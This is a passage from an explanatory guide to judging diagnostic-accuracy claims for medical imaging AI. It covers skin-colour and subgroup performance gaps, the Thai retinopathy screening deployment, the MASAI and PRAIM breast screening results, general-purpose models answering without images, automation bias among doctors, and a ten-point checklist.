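An average can also hide a group of patients for whom a model works badly. The clearest evidence concerns skin colour. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three programs for detecting skin cancer on 656 photographs whose diagnoses came from biopsies. One had an AUROC of 0.72 on the lightest skin types and 0.57 on the darkest. Another had 0.61 on the lightest and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the darkest. Further training on varied images largely closed the gap, so the cause was probably a lack of dark skin in the training data. These programs are old, and their results shouldn't be applied to current products, but a supplier should be able to show the same comparison for its own product.

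For chest X-rays, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on large public collections wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were female, under 20, Black or Hispanic. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference between women and men in MedCLIP's AUROC for collapsed lungs. But two groups with equal AUROC can still differ in sensitivity, because the same threshold can fall at different points in their score distributions. A fair comparison therefore needs each group's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

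The number of cases in each group also matters. For an enlarged heart, MedCLIP's AUROC was 0.917 on one maker's machines and 0.893 on the other's, with more than 900 cases from each. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC of 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics machines is based on only four cases, so it is almost no evidence of how well the model detects the condition on those machines.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

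Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Google developed a network that detects this damage in photographs of the eye, with sensitivity and specificity above 90% in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines the network's use in 11 Thai clinics.

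In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Most clinics had no dark room, so nurses took the photographs in ordinary light, when patients' pupils were too small. Some rejected images were only slightly blurred, which frustrated nurses who could see the retina well enough themselves. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

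None of this would show up in a test on stored photographs, because stored collections usually leave out the bad ones. Suppose a system rejects the images of 21% of patients, whether or not they have the disease, and has 90% sensitivity on the images it accepts. Of 100 patients with the disease, it finds 71, misses eight and gives no answer for 21. Rejecting a poor image is still safer than guessing, provided the patient can get to the specialist.

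A later study in Thailand had much better results. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed more than 7,600 patients at nine clinics in the national screening programme, where the system produced a result immediately and a specialist checked it afterwards. For sight-threatening damage, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. Specificity was 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The network was therefore accurate under working conditions, and the earlier difficulties came mainly from lighting, internet connections and the rules for rejected images.

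### Breast screening trials

The strongest evidence in favour of image-reading programs comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, chance decided how radiologists would read each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a program first gave each one a risk score. One radiologist then read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström and colleagues published the cancers found in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues followed in January 2026 with the interval cancers, which come to light between a clear screening result and the next appointment:

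| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, not yet invasive | 68 | 45 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the group with the program, with 44% less reading and hardly any more false alarms. No test on stored images could show this, because the result also depends on what the radiologists did with the scores.

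There were 12% fewer interval cancers per woman with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This meets the trial's aim of showing that the program would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it doesn't prove that the program lowers the rate.

Sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Doctors knew of 420 cancers in the group with the program and 355 in the group without it. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about as many in each should have had cancer. Most of the difference of 65 is therefore probably due to cancers in the second group that nobody had found yet. Some of the extra cancers found with the program would have become dangerous, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those does harm. Later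 screening rounds can help show how many there were of each.

PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites, tested a different program in ordinary practice (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without). The radiologists chose when to use the program, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the analysis could not correct for. This is less worrying because the results agree with those of the randomised trial.

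Both results apply to the program, threshold and radiologists working together, in countries where two doctors normally read each mammogram. In countries where only one does, such as the United States, this arrangement would save less work, and its other effects could differ.

### General-purpose models and X-rays

Many people now show medical images to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave several of these models 50 difficult cases to diagnose from the image. Radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% on the same cases, more than the trainees. These models are now about a year old, and their successors probably do better. The cases were deliberately unusual, so the figures don't apply to everyday X-rays.

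Models can also often answer medical exam questions without the picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions based on cases in a medical journal, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 81% to 68%. A model should instead point out that the image is missing. A hospital can test for this by mixing in requests with no image, a blank image or an X-ray of the wrong body part, and counting how often the model gives a diagnosis anyway. Such images do turn up in practice. Pedersen and colleagues found a plain grey picture in one public collection of chest X-rays, and a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease in another.

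The wording given to the model also affects its accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues tested models on the same images and changed only the descriptions of tuberculosis that the models compared them with. CheXficient, which specialises in chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.835 with a phrase in the style of a radiology report and 0.622 with one stating that tuberculosis "is present" or "is absent". No wording was best for all models. An accuracy figure for such a model therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and a hospital that lets doctors type their own questions will get a range of error rates.

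### When doctors follow wrong advice

In most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision, which should catch some of a model's errors. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have seen that it was wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

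| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The radiologists had to choose one of several categories of suspicion, so some of these mistakes were small. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be with a good program, although that should have made the radiologists warier of them.

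Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to find the cause of breathing failure in short case descriptions with chest X-rays. Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by about three percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Adding a heat map to the biased advice hardly helped, as accuracy was still about nine points lower than with no advice. This fits the finding that heat maps are poor at revealing errors.

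If these figures held generally, and a model gave harmful advice in a share s of cases and ordinary advice in the rest, the gain would be 3(1 − s) − 11s points, which reaches zero when s is about 21%. A model that was safely below that share at its own hospital could exceed it at a new one, and doctors might then do better without it.

One way to reduce the effect is to have doctors record their own opinion before they see the model's advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed with the model less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. This approach is therefore most useful when doctors are good at the task themselves.

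The German screening program used a more selective version. If a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning to prompt a second look. This happened in about 1.5% of examinations and led to the discovery of 204 cancers. The radiologist had already formed an opinion before seeing the warning, and warnings were rare enough to deserve attention. This method can't correct the opposite error, in which the absence of a warning reassures a doctor who was unsure.

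### A checklist for claims of diagnostic accuracy

1. **Who did not have the disease?** If the comparison group was healthy, ask for the result against patients with similar symptoms and other illnesses.
2. **Did one hospital, scanner or collection supply most of the cases?** If so, ask for the AUROC within each source. A combined figure higher than all of them is a warning sign.
3. **Were the test patients new to the model?** Brain, eye and malaria collections have all had patients or copied images in both the training and test sets.
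4. **Who set the threshold, and on which images?** Look for sensitivity and specificity at a threshold that was fixed before the test. AUROC alone can't show whether the alarms will work.
5. **How many true cases were there at the other hospitals?** With 50 or fewer, expect an uncertainty of eight percentage points or more in either direction.
6. **What happened to unusable images?** Count them as unanswered cases, and ask where those patients would go.
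7. **How large are the errors for each group of patients?** Ask for the number of cases in each group as well as the rates.
8. **How common is the disease where you will use the model?** Recalculate the share of alarms that will be right there.
9. **Did the test include doctors?** If they will see the model's advice, ask how accurate they were when it was wrong.
10. **Did anyone follow up the patients with a clear result?** Without this, nobody knows how many cases the model missed. Ask too whether a similar group of patients went through the usual care for comparison.
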